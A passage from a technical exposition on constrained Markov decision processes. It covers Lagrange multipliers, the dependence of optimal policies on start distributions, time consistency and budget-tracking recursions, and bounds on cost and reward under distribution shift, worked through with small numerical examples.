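For λ up to 1, this equals 1 + λ(1 − 2β). If β is below 1/2, the value rises with λ, so the best λ is 0. If β is above 1/2, the value falls until λ reaches 1 and then rises, so the best λ is 1.

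| β | x(L, stay) | x(L, move) | x(R) | Best probability of staying | λ | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8/9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | anything from 1 up | 0 |

λ measures how much reward a slightly larger budget would bring. At β = 0.6, raising the budget from 0 to 0.1 lifts the best reward from 0.8 to 0.9. At β = 0.49, a larger budget is worth nothing. At β = 0.51 extra budget is worth its full price, but only for the first 0.02, which is enough to let the agent always move.

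The height of the jump in λ is the reward per unit of cost from a move out of L. With γ = 1/4, a move adds 4/3 in reward at a net cost of 2/3, so λ jumps to 2 instead of 1, at β = 2/3.

In the hazard example, the budget binds for every feasible probability h of starting in H, and λ is 1/2 in each case because going fast adds 1 to the reward and 2 to the cost. If h exceeds 1/4, the dual objective decreases without bound as λ grows, which proves that the original problem is infeasible.

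λ can take more than one step when different starts offer different returns. Suppose that going fast costs 1 from either of two start states but earns 3 from A and 1 from B, that going slow costs and earns nothing, and that the budget is 0.5. The best policy spends the budget on A first. If fewer than half the episodes begin in A, some budget remains for B, and another unit would go to B, so λ = 1. If more than half begin in A, the budget runs out there, the agent always goes slow from B, and λ = 3. More starts in A therefore change what the agent does from B, although nothing about B is different.

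Ding and colleagues show that any policy that meets the budget with slack gives an upper bound on the multiplier λ, equal to the reward the policy gives up compared with the best compliant policy, divided by its slack. In the left-right example, when 1/2 ≤ β < 1, always staying gives up 1 − β in reward and has slack 1 − β, so the bound is 1, which is the exact value of λ. At β = 1 the slack is zero and this bound no longer holds, as the last row of the table shows.

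### Why the right price does not give the right policy

Even with the correct λ, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and solving the resulting ordinary MDP may not identify the optimal policy for the constrained problem. In the table, the correct λ is always 1 between β = 1/2 and β = 1, while the best probability of staying ranges from 0 to 1. All of these policies must therefore be optimal in the same ordinary MDP, so solving it doesn't determine which one to use for a given β.

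At λ = 1, moving from L has a value of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. At β = 3/4, the three policies below all have a penalised reward of 0.5.

| Policy from L | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Always moving exceeds the budget, and always staying gives up half the available reward. An ordinary MDP solver would normally return one of these two policies, since it looks for a deterministic one. Adjusting the multiplier λ doesn't help, because the agent always moves at λ = 0.99 and always stays at λ = 1.01.

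*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the plan the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, but only the even mixture gives the opponent nothing to exploit. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also warns that some policies that are best at the correct multiplier don't solve the constrained problem. If λ is positive, the ones that do are those whose average cost equals d exactly, and that average depends on μ.

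The tie also causes problems for algorithms that learn λ along with the policy, raising λ when the policy violates the constraint and lowering it otherwise. If λ changes slowly, the policy has time to respond fully to each value of λ, so it swings between the two extremes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this in a simulation with one state and two actions, where the best policy takes each action half the time. The policy kept oscillating when λ changed slowly. When λ changed quickly and the policy slowly, the policy settled near 1/2 after some worrying swings. According to the post, nearly all the learning papers that used two speeds had made λ the slow one.

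Many convergence proofs avoid the problem by averaging over training. Ding and colleagues object that the average can meet the budget while individual policies exceed it, which matters if one of them is controlling a machine. They prove that the latest policy converges under two methods. One adds a bonus for randomness, which breaks the tie, and the other bases each update on a prediction of the next. With either method, an operator can't tell from the learned λ how to mix the actions when the start-state distribution changes.

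### When the start distribution drops out

μ stops affecting the choice of policy if λ = 0 solves the dual for every start distribution, that is, if the policy with the most reward keeps within the budget from every start state. The left-right example with γ of at least 1/2 is such a case. For smaller γ, λ = 0 works over part of the range. With γ = 0, that part runs up to β = 1/2, and an operator who is sure of staying in it needn't know β any more precisely.

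Even without a cost budget, the optimal policy can depend on μ if other restrictions tie states together. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) models an attacker who must choose the same action in every state of a group. Choosing the best action for a group means weighting its states by their occupancy, which depends on μ. The restriction also makes the optimisation problem nonlinear, and the paper solves it separately for each possible start state.

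Long-run averages offer another way out. If the flow equations are scaled so that the counts add up to 1, the term for the start becomes (1 − γ)μ(s). At γ = 0.99 it carries a weight of 1%, and as γ approaches 1 it vanishes. What remains is

y(s) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′), with all the y(s, a) adding up to 1,

where y(s, a) is the share of time that the agent spends in s taking a. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) solves a linear program of this type for models that are unichain. This is the condition behind the round-robin result above: under every memoryless deterministic policy the agent settles into a single recurrent class, the same set of states wherever it starts, so long-run averages don't depend on μ.

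The condition is essential. Suppose the hazard example repeats forever, and an agent that starts in H or S stays there. The average cost and reward are then the same as in the one-step version. A program without μ would place the agent in S all the time and report a reward of 0.5, even at h = 0.3, where no policy satisfies the cost constraint. A discount factor close to 1 makes the coefficient of μ small, but with the budget scaled to the longer horizon, the problem still becomes infeasible at h = 1/4.

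A model that is not unichain can still have a policy that is optimal from every start state. The left-right example is not unichain, because an agent that always stays never leaves the state it starts in, whether L or R. But any policy that moves with positive probability ends up in R and has a long-run average reward of 1 and cost of −1 for every β, so all such policies are optimal from every start state.

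The drawback of this independence is that a long-run average gives no weight to anything that happens before the agent settles into its long-run behavior. If a robot hits someone once as it leaves the gate and then works without incident, its average cost tends to zero.

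## Starting in a state and arriving in it

Starting every episode in the same state doesn't remove the dependence on start states, because the same conflict can appear later in the episode. We can add a state x to the hazard example and start every episode there. From x the agent moves to H with probability h and to S otherwise, at no cost and without discounting. The averages are the same as before, so with h = 0.1 and a budget of 1, the best policy goes fast from S with probability 1/3. But an agent that starts in S with a budget of 1 should go fast with probability 1/2. The best policy in S therefore depends on whether the agent started there or arrived from x, even though the available actions and everything that can follow are the same.

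This can't happen in an ordinary MDP. According to Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches with positive probability. If a better continuation existed from one of those states, the agent could adopt it there without changing anything else and increase its expected return. This argument can fail under a budget, because the better continuation may use more of the budget and push the average over the limit.

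### Haviv's example

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example whose only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) and *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) both try to resolve this conflict.

The agent starts in state x. With probability 1/2 it enters chain 1, and otherwise it moves to state y, where it chooses between action a, which leads to chain 2, and action b, which leads to chain 3. Each chain is a set of states that the agent can never leave, and some of those states are bad. The expected long-run share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

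| Chain | How the agent gets there | Share of time in bad states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance from x | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | action a in y | 0.05 | 10 |
| 3 | action b in y | 0.1 | 20 |

From x, action a gives an average of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.125, exactly the limit. Action b gives 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, so choosing b with even a small probability would exceed the limit. The only feasible policy from x therefore always chooses a. If the agent starts in y, however, b gives 0.1, which is within the limit, and its reward is twice that of a.

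An agent in y can no longer enter chain 1, but chain 1 is the reason it is not allowed to choose b. Chong and colleagues connect this to Shapiro's requirement, from the theory of risk-averse planning, that a decision should not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows to be impossible.

Haviv's example needs separate chains because it uses long-run averages, which would otherwise be the same from x and y. When costs add up over a finite or discounted episode, the conflict can arise without separate chains, as the hazard example shows.

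### The limit that remains at y

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. Let p be the probability that the agent is in y at a given step, and let K be the average cost value of the other states it may be in at that step, both under the policy that is optimal from x. The constraint at x requires p times the cost value of y, plus (1 − p)K, to be at most d. Hence

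cost value of y ≤ (d − (1 − p)K)/p.

In Haviv's example, p is 0.5 and K is 0.2, so the limit at y is (0.125 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.05, and only action a meets it. Chong and colleagues describe the difference between 0.125 and 0.05 as the part of the limit that the agent "spent" on the way from x to y. In the hazard example, the formula gives S a limit of (1 − 4h)/(1 − h). At h = 0.1 this is 2/3, the expected cost of going fast one time in three.

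Their theorem is that a policy that is optimal from x is also optimal from y under the changed limit. A replacement argument shows why. Suppose another continuation from y met the limit of 0.05 and earned more. The agent could then keep its original policy everywhere else and switch to this continuation on reaching y. The overall average would stay within 0.125 and the overall reward would rise, so the original policy would not have been optimal from x. (For discounted or finite sums, the cost that the agent expects to incur before reaching y also has to come out of the budget. In a long-run average it vanishes.)

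Chong and colleagues prove the theorem differently, from conditions on a Lagrange multiplier λ. These conditions require the reward plus λ times the unused part of the limit to have the same long-run average in every chain the agent may enter. Haviv's example doesn't satisfy them, because the average is −0.075λ in chain 1 and 10 + 0.075λ in chain 2, and no λ ≥ 0 makes these equal. The limit of 0.05 is still correct because the replacement argument doesn't depend on these conditions.

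### The lottery winner's allowance

The limit at y can also be looser than the original one. This happens when the other states are cheap and y is unlikely, and Chong and colleagues illustrate it with an example called "squander or save". A person wins a lottery with a small probability ε. A winner either squanders the money or saves it, and a loser either buys a yacht or doesn't. The overall chance of going broke must be at most 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, turn the story into a two-step problem with these numbers:

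| Outcome | Choice | Chance of going broke | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | squander | 1 | 50 |
| Win | save | 0.05 | 30 |
| Lose | buy a yacht | 0.4 | 20 |
| Lose | no yacht | 0.2 | 10 |

If the person doesn't buy a yacht after losing, the limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.2(1 − ε))/ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε. This is 1.2 when ε = 0.1, and about 100,000 when ε is one in a million. Since a probability can't exceed 1, any behavior after a win meets the limit once ε is 1/8 or less. (Chong and colleagues put the threshold at 1/11, but their formula gives 1/8.) With ε = 0.1, squandering after a win makes the overall chance of going broke 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and the expected enjoyment 14, compared with 12 for saving.

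The winner may squander the money only because winning is so unlikely. The averaged constraint has the same weakness for rare start states.

Chong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, and randomising changes the answer for these numbers. A yacht adds 10 to enjoyment and 0.2 to the chance of going broke, which is 50 per unit of risk. Squandering adds 20 to enjoyment and 0.95 to that chance, or about 21 per unit, so the best random policy uses the spare risk on yachts. With ε = 0.1, it saves after every win and buys a yacht after 64% of losses, for an expected enjoyment of 17.75. But randomising doesn't remove the problem in general. If squandering were worth more than 77.5 instead of 50, the best random policy would squander after every win too.

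### Re-planning along the way

An agent might instead solve the problem again in each state, with the original limit. In Haviv's example, it would plan to choose a, but on arriving in y it would choose b. Each plan would be feasible when made, but the agent's actual behaviour would average 0.15 from x. In the lottery example, the change goes the other way. A person restricted to deterministic policies plans to squander, but after winning applies the limit of 0.3 again and saves.

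A policy that avoids such reversals is time consistent. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines this to mean that at every stage, the rest of the policy is optimal given the history so far. Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, call time consistency a minimal requirement for rational decisions, partly because re-planning can leave an agent worse off in every possible outcome.

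Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, show this with a traveller who minimises the expected travel time from A to C, subject to a variance of at most 360 min². Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and the traveller finds out which only on reaching B or B′. Each is 10 minutes from A, and going from B′ to B takes 5 minutes. The road from B to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. The road from B′ to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic; in busy traffic it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 otherwise.

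| Policy | Expected time from A | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 72.0 | 576 |
| A–B′–C | 75.2 | 313 |
| A–B′–B–C | 77.0 | 576 |
| A–B′, then via B if normal, straight to C if busy | 71.2 | 359 |
| A–B′, then straight to C if normal, via B if busy | 81.0 | 484 |

The best feasible plan goes to B′, then via B in normal traffic and straight to C in busy traffic. Suppose the traveller reaches B′, finds busy traffic and re-plans. The road straight to C now has a variance of 1,024, far above the limit, so the traveller goes via B, which takes 115 minutes with no variance. The route via B is also the best choice in normal traffic, so a traveller who re-plans always takes A–B′–B–C. This takes 65 minutes in normal traffic and 125 in busy traffic, in both cases 5 minutes longer than going directly through B. Measured from A, its variance is 576, so re-planning also breaks the original limit.

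The traveller can make the same mistake without any constraint. If the goal is to minimise the average of the worst 20% of travel times, the two best plans from A both go to B′, and the best continuation from B′ goes through B in either kind of traffic.

A budget on expected cost can also have this effect on an agent that uses only deterministic policies. Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 1 and can take a job with reward 5 and no cost. It can instead give up 1 unit of reward to visit a dispatch desk, where it gets an ordinary job or a rush job with equal probability. The ordinary job has reward 5 and no cost. The rush job has reward 10 and cost 2 if the robot works fast, or reward 5 and no cost if it works slowly. The best plan from the start is to visit the desk and do rush jobs fast, which gives an expected reward of 6.5 at an expected cost of 1. But if the robot gets a rush job and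 re-plans with a budget of 1, it has to work slowly because working fast would exceed the budget. Its total reward is then 4 whichever job it gets, although it could have received 5 without visiting the desk.

### When a plan stays optimal

Osogami and Morimura give a sufficient condition for the optimal policy to stay optimal in every state it reaches. The condition requires that any policy that satisfies the constraint now also satisfies it in every state the policy can lead to. It also requires the objective to rank one policy above another now if the first will be at least as good in every case at the next step and better in some.

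Expected reward meets the requirement for objectives. The average of the worst 20% of outcomes doesn't, because an improvement to the other outcomes can leave it unchanged. A limit on the largest possible total cost meets the requirement for constraints, because the set of possible outcomes can only shrink as the episode unfolds. A budget on expected cost doesn't, because expected cost can rise along the way. In Haviv's example, it is 0.125 at x but rises to 0.2 if the agent enters chain 1.

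The requirement on constraints is also necessary, in the sense that for any constraint without this property, Osogami and Morimura construct a problem in which a feasible policy later becomes infeasible. Their proof gives every policy the same reward, so a better objective can't prevent this.

A designer can give any constraint the property by also imposing it in every state the agent may reach later, which turns a cost budget into an all-state constraint. This would stop the traveller from making a plan that later becomes infeasible. But none of the five policies in the table satisfies the stronger requirement. Three have too much variance from A, and the other two take the uncertain road from B′ in busy traffic.

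### Limits that hold in every episode

Haviv recommends a sample-path constraint, which limits the long-run share of time in bad states with probability one instead of on average. A policy then meets the limit from x exactly when it meets the limit from every state it can reach from x, so the agent never has to change the limit. In the lottery example, this rules out squandering, however unlikely a win is. Chong and colleagues describe a variant in which a winner can buy a yacht without much risk of going broke, but a loser can't. There, the sample-path constraint permits the purchase, but only after a win.

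But in Haviv's original example, it leaves no feasible policy. Half of all episodes enter chain 1, where the share of bad states is 0.2, and nothing the agent does in y can change that. Haviv noticed this but, according to Chong and colleagues, offered no solution.

Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, notes that constraints that must hold with probability one often leave no feasible policy. They suit resource allocation better, because there the agent knows how much each action will use. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* finds that sample-path and expected-cost constraints are equivalent for certain classes of problems but lead to different feasible and optimal policies in many others.

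Solving the problem is less of an obstacle. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* proves that if any policy meets the constraint, some memoryless policy comes arbitrarily close to the best reward. It also gives an algorithm that finds such a policy by dividing the states into the sets in which the agent can settle.

### Constraining only what a decision can affect

Chong and colleagues propose to leave chain 1 out of the constraint, because the agent cannot control whether it goes there. If the limit of 0.125 applies only to chains 2 and 3, action b is feasible and best whether the agent started in y or arrived there from x.

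But the agent then spends an average of 15% of its time in bad states when it starts in x, which the original constraint prohibited. The original constraint is also violated in the hazard example. If the budget of 1 excludes the unavoidable cost of H, the problem is always feasible, and going fast from S with probability 1/2 is the best policy for every start distribution. But the average cost is then 4h + (1 − h) = 1 + 3h, which exceeds 1 whenever h is positive.

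Whether it is acceptable to leave unavoidable costs out of the constraint depends on what the limit is for. If the limit is a standard for judging the agent's decisions, it makes little sense to count costs the agent can't influence. If the costs draw on a shared resource, such as a battery or a maintenance fund, the unavoidable ones use it up even when the constraint leaves them out.

The proposal also needs care when the agent has some control earlier. Suppose the agent in x could reduce the probability of entering chain 1. With no limit on chain 1, the constraint would give it no reason to do so. To give it one, the designer would have to count the bad states of chain 1 against the decision in x but not against the decision in y.

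### Carrying the remaining budget

The changed limit at y suggests a different approach, which is to treat the remaining budget as part of the state. Let U(s, b) be the highest reward value the agent can achieve from state s with a remaining budget b. In each step it chooses an action a and also a budget b′(s′) for each state s′ that might come next. For expected costs, the recursion of Chow and Pavone amounts to

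U(s, b) = the largest, over a and b′, of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′, b′(s′)),

subject to c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′) ≤ b.

Each b′(s′) must also be at least the lowest cost value that any policy can achieve from s′. In words, the agent subtracts the current step's cost from its budget and divides what is left among the possible next states. Only the average of those states' budgets has to stay within what is left. If the agent may randomise, it also divides the budget among its actions. In Haviv's example, chain 1 needs a budget of 0.2, so y can have at most 0.05, as before.

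The plan is now time consistent, because an agent that arrives in y with a budget of 0.05 faces the same problem as one that starts in y with 0.05. Chow and Pavone prove that the optimal policy remains optimal for every later pair of state and remaining budget. They also show that if the agent always allocates its whole budget, the sum of the cost so far and the remaining budget has a constant expected value throughout the episode. The sum itself can still rise during an episode, as it does when Haviv's agent enters chain 1, so the recursion doesn't limit the total cost of any single episode.

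The same idea applies to the start of an episode. Once U is known, a designer facing a new start distribution only has to divide d among the start states, choosing budgets b(s) that maximise Σ μ(s) U(s, b(s)) while keeping Σ μ(s) b(s) at most d. In the hazard example, H needs a budget of 4, and U(S, b) = b/2 for budgets up to 2. With h = 0.2, S gets a budget of (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25, which allows going fast one time in eight. This is the policy found earlier.

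Carrying the budget doesn't prevent excessive allowances. Chow and Pavone apply their method to the lottery with ε = 0.1 and conclude that the person should save after a win and not buy a yacht after a loss, which gives an expected enjoyment of 12. But their recursion also allows a budget of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, since the average of 0.28 is within the limit. The winner can then squander the money, which raises the expected enjoyment to 14.

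Chow and Pavone then set the budget for each outcome to its cost under their chosen policy plus a slack that is the same for every outcome. Saving after a win and not buying a yacht after a loss has an average risk of 0.185, which leaves a slack of 0.115. The budget is therefore 0.165 after a win, too little for squandering, and 0.315 after a loss, too little for a yacht. With the better policy, the same rule gives 1.02 after a win, which is enough for squandering, and 0.22 after a loss, so the budgets depend on which policy the designer starts from. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar rule in reinforcement learning, setting the next budget to the predicted cost value of the next state plus the current slack divided by γ.

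Misra and colleagues object to any limit that changes with past outcomes, because they think a safety guarantee should not depend on those outcomes. They want the limit to hold from every state. Like the objection to averaging over start states, this one is stronger when the limit is on danger to bystanders than when it is on electricity use.

### What the extra state costs

For a given start distribution, the agent doesn't need to track its budget to satisfy the averaged constraint, since a memoryless policy can achieve the same reward and cost. Adding the budget to the state is useful if the start distribution or the budget may change, or if someone will re-plan mid-episode. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) trains policies that take the current budget as an input and output the next budget along with the action, so an operator can change the budget without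 training a new policy.

Adding the remaining budget to the state gives even a two-state problem infinitely many states, because the budget is a real number. If every cost is a multiple of 0.1 and the budget is 1, an agent that tracks its undiscounted cumulative cost needs only 11 levels per state, but it needs 1,001 if the costs are multiples of 0.001. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) study budgets that the agent must never exceed. They show that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the cumulative cost, and that their algorithms are efficient as long as the costs don't need too much precision.

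Limits that hold with probability one have a simpler recursion than limits on expected cost. The agent subtracts the cost of each step from the remaining budget and doesn't have to divide that budget among possible next states. Piunovskiy solves an example in which a single server has a fixed total budget and can work fast at a cost of e per step. The best policy is to work fast whenever a customer is present and at least e remains.

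For a limit on expected cost, Piunovskiy describes using the probability distribution over states as the state, instead of choosing a budget for each next state. The start distribution μ then becomes the start state of the new problem. In the server example, suppose that working fast costs 1 and the remaining expected budget is 0.3. If the server is busy with probability 0.2, it can work fast every time it is busy in the next step. If it is busy with probability 0.5, it can do so at most 60% of the time. With n original states, the new state consists of n − 1 probabilities (the last is fixed because they add up to 1) and the budget, so this method quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

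*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) explains that whether a problem is time consistent can depend on what information the decisions use. Adding a constraint on a probability can destroy consistency if decisions still depend only on the usual state, so the state has to be extended. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, treat the constraint level as a parameter, like the initial state, and ask for solutions that remain optimal for all its values.

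Under some constraints, an optimal policy needs memory. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) limit the expected future cost after every history the agent may encounter, with a separate limit for each state. In one example, the agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃, where it can do nothing or take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit is 0 in s₁ and 1 in the other two states. A memoryless policy can never take the action, because doing so would violate the limit in episodes that begin in s₁. A policy that remembers the start state can take the action after s₂, for an expected reward of γ/2.

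Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best memoryless policy for such problems is NP-hard. Allowing memory makes the problem easier. Their agent tracks the reward and the cost it still has to achieve, updating both after each step instead of storing its history. For a fixed discount factor, the computing time grows polynomially with the problem's size and the precision.

The basic version of their algorithm runs in polynomial time but can still be slow, because it rounds the pairs to a grid and checks every point. With γ = 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1 for reward and 0.2 for violations of the cost limits, the grid has about four million points for each state. Their practical implementation instead searches directly for the corners of each set of achievable pairs.

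Some violation of the limits is computationally hard to avoid in general. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a polynomial-time method for constraints on expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a budget, and on the cost of every episode. Its policies lose no reward but may exceed the budget by a small amount chosen in advance. The paper proves that no polynomial-time method can give a better guarantee for this whole class of constraints unless P = NP.

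## How far a policy can be trusted under another start distribution

An operator who knows a policy's cost value V_c(s) for each start state s and the new start-state distribution μ can compute the new average cost exactly, as Σ μ(s) V_c(s). Bounds are useful when the operator knows only roughly how much the start distribution may change, or wants to know how much reward a better policy could bring without solving the constrained problem again.

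### How much the average cost can move

The total-variation distance D is one measure of how far the new start distribution μ₁ is from the old one μ₀. It is half the sum of |μ₁(s) − μ₀(s)| over all states. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) lists two equivalent definitions. D is the smallest share of episodes whose start must change to turn one distribution into the other. It is also half the largest possible difference between a function's averages under μ₀ and μ₁, among functions with values between −1 and 1.

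To apply this to cost, subtract the midpoint of the range of V_c over the start states, then divide by half the width of that range. The result lies between −1 and 1, so its average changes by at most 2D. Undoing the scaling gives

change in average cost ≤ D × (largest V_c − smallest V_c).

In the hazard example, the policy tuned to h = 0.1 has a cost value of 4 from H and 2/3 from S, a spread of 10/3. Raising h to 0.2 changes the start of one episode in ten, so D = 0.1 and the cost can rise by at most 1/3. The actual rise, from 1 to 1.33, equals this bound. With two start states the bound is always exact, because each changed start switches from one state to the other and changes the cost value by the full spread.

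With more start states, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the delivery robot, whose cost value is 1 from the depot and 15 from the gate, can also start at a loading bay with a cost value of 2. If a tenth of episodes start at the bay instead of the depot, the average cost value rises by 0.1, but the bound allows for a rise of 1.4 because it is calculated as if those episodes started at the gate.

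Total variation also ignores how close two states are. If every episode used to start at one point and now starts ten centimetres away, D is 1, the largest value possible. Gibbs and Su describe the Wasserstein distance, which instead measures how far the starts have to move on average. If V_c changes by at most L per metre, the average cost changes by at most L times this distance, so a ten-centimetre shift adds at most 0.1L. Finding L is difficult because a policy's cost can jump at the edge of a step or a wall.

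### When no start becomes much more common

An operator may be more confident about the ratio of new to original probabilities, for example that no start state will become more than twice as likely as it was. If the largest allowed ratio is 1/α, the worst distribution puts as much weight as possible on the costliest starts. The highest possible average cost is then the average of V_c over the costliest fraction α of the original starts. In finance, this tail average is called the conditional value at risk.

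Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use this result to test prediction models. They consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, which amounts to the same limit on ratios. The tail average also equals the smallest value, over all numbers η, of

η + (1/α) × average of max(V_c − η, 0),

which is easier to compute when there are many start states.

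For the hazard policy, doubling h from 0.1 to 0.2 means α = 1/2. The costliest half of the original starts consists of all the H starts, with weight 0.1, and S starts with weight 0.4. Their average cost is

(0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 2/3)/0.5 = 1.33,

which again matches the actual cost.

The two bounds rest on different assumptions and can differ greatly for rare starts. Suppose one episode in a thousand begins in a state with a cost value of 1,000 and the rest begin in states with a cost value of 1, so the average is about 2. If no start becomes more than twice as likely, the average stays below 3. If a tenth of the starts may change in any way, the average can reach about 102.

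The calculation can also be reversed to find the largest ratio at which the policy still meets its budget. Li, Namkoong and Xia's certificate of robustness is the smallest α at which the tail average is still acceptable. The delivery robot starts at the gate on 10% of days and has a budget of 3. Its tail average is 1 + 1.4/α, which is at most 3 if α is at least 0.7. Gate starts can therefore become up to 1/0.7 times as common, which raises their share to 1/7, the limit found earlier. The hazard policy tuned to h = 0.1 has a certificate of 1, so it has no margin for a ratio above 1. As α approaches 0, the tail average approaches the highest cost value of any start.

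Estimating the tail average from recorded episodes is harder than it looks. An operator sees the total cost of each episode, which depends on luck as well as on the start state, while the bound needs the average for each start state. At h = 0.1, the hazard policy goes fast on a third of its S starts. The costliest half of its *episodes* then has an average cost of

(0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0)/0.5 = 2,

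which is well above the correct 1.33, because it treats the decision to go fast as if it were a kind of start. Li, Namkoong and Xia face the same problem with prediction errors. They fit a model of the expected error on one part of the data, compute the tail average on another, and correct for the error of the first step.

### Tightening the budget in advance

If the start distribution may shift after training, a designer can train with a budget below d and keep the difference as a safety margin. Ding and colleagues mention that their methods can use the same technique against another source of error, making the constraint somewhat stricter to ensure that the last policy of a training run doesn't violate the original constraint.

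The total-variation bound gives the size of the reserve, D times the spread of V_c. The spread depends on the policy, which the designer doesn't have yet, but the designer can safely use the largest spread any policy can have. In the hazard example this is 4, for a policy that always goes slow from S. To prepare for D = 0.1, the designer lowers the budget from 1 to 0.6. The best policy at h = 0.1 then goes fast with probability 1/9, and if h rises to 0.2, its cost is 0.98.

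Using the policy's own spread removes the remaining slack. If q is the probability of going fast from S, the spread is 4 − 2q, and the requirement is

0.4 + 1.8q + 0.1 × (4 − 2q) ≤ 1,

so q can be 1/8. This corresponds to a training budget of 0.625. It is also the best policy for h = 0.2, as it should be, since with two start states the worst shift of this size is simply h = 0.2.

Keeping the reserve gives up much of the reward if the shift never comes. At h = 0.1, this policy earns only 0.11 of a possible 0.3. The Lagrange multiplier λ of the original problem, which is the marginal reward per unit of budget, gives an estimate of this loss in advance. Because the best reward is concave in the budget, tightening the budget by some amount loses at least λ times that amount. Here λ is 1/2 and the tightening is 0.375, so the loss is at least 0.19, which is also the actual loss.

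Tightening also has a limit. No policy can have an average cost below 0.4 at h = 0.1, so with a spread of 4 the designer can prepare only for D up to 0.15. That corresponds to h = 0.25, above which no policy satisfies the constraint.

The linear program can't express the more direct requirement that one policy meet the budget under several start distributions at once. Each set of visit counts belongs to one μ, and requiring two sets to come from the same memoryless policy produces equations containing products of unknowns. Tercan and Ozay note that robust versions of constrained problems lead to such bilinear programs, or to heuristic algorithms that guarantee only a local solution.

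### Measuring violation and lost reward together

A policy that stays within budget under the new distribution may still earn much less than it could. The usual measure of this shortfall is regret, the best reward a compliant policy can achieve minus the policy's reward. Regret can be misleading for a policy that exceeds its budget, because it can make the policy look better than optimal. In the left-right example with γ = 0, the policy tuned to β = 0.6 earns 0.7 at β = 0.9, where the best compliant policy earns 0.2, giving a regret of −0.5.

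Tercan and Ozay therefore use a pair of numbers, (δ, ε). A policy has (δ, ε)-regret if its average cost exceeds the budget by at most δ and its reward is within ε of the best reward achievable *with the budget raised by δ*. Raising the budget allows the best policy the same extra cost.

At β = 0.9, the left-right policy has an average cost of 0.5 against a budget of 0, so δ is 0.5. It earns 0.7, which is also the most any policy could earn with a budget of 0.5, so ε is 0. At β = 0.3, the policy stays within the budget and earns 0.9 out of a possible 1, so δ is 0 and ε is 0.1. A positive δ and a positive ε call for different responses, because only a positive δ means that the policy violates the constraint.

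δ is easy to compute because it depends only on the policy's own cost values, but computing ε requires the best reward under the new distribution, which normally means solving the problem again.

### Three bounds on the best reward

Shwartz and Altman (1991) used a general linear program to study how the optimal value and policy of a constrained problem change with its parameters. Tercan and Ozay say that such work on continuity and stability had not produced numerical methods for measuring the effect of a new start distribution, and they derive three bounds for this purpose.

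**Duality.** A dual solution found for μ₀, consisting of a value W(s) for each state and a multiplier λ, still satisfies the dual program's constraints under μ₁, since μ doesn't appear in them. It may no longer be the minimum, so its value can only be too high:

best reward under μ₁ ≤ Σ μ₁(s) W(s) + λd.

This is the tangent at μ₀ to the graph of the best reward against μ. The graph is concave, so it never rises above the tangent.

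In the left-right example, β = 0.6 gives λ = 1, W(L) = 0 and W(R) = 2. With a budget of 0, the upper bound on reward at any other β is 2(1 − β). At β = 0.9 the bound is 0.2, which equals the best achievable reward. At β = 0.3 it is 1.4, although no policy can earn more than 1. The bound is exact wherever λ = 1 is still an optimal multiplier, which is when β ≥ 1/2. Below 1/2, the budget no longer binds and the optimal multiplier is 0.

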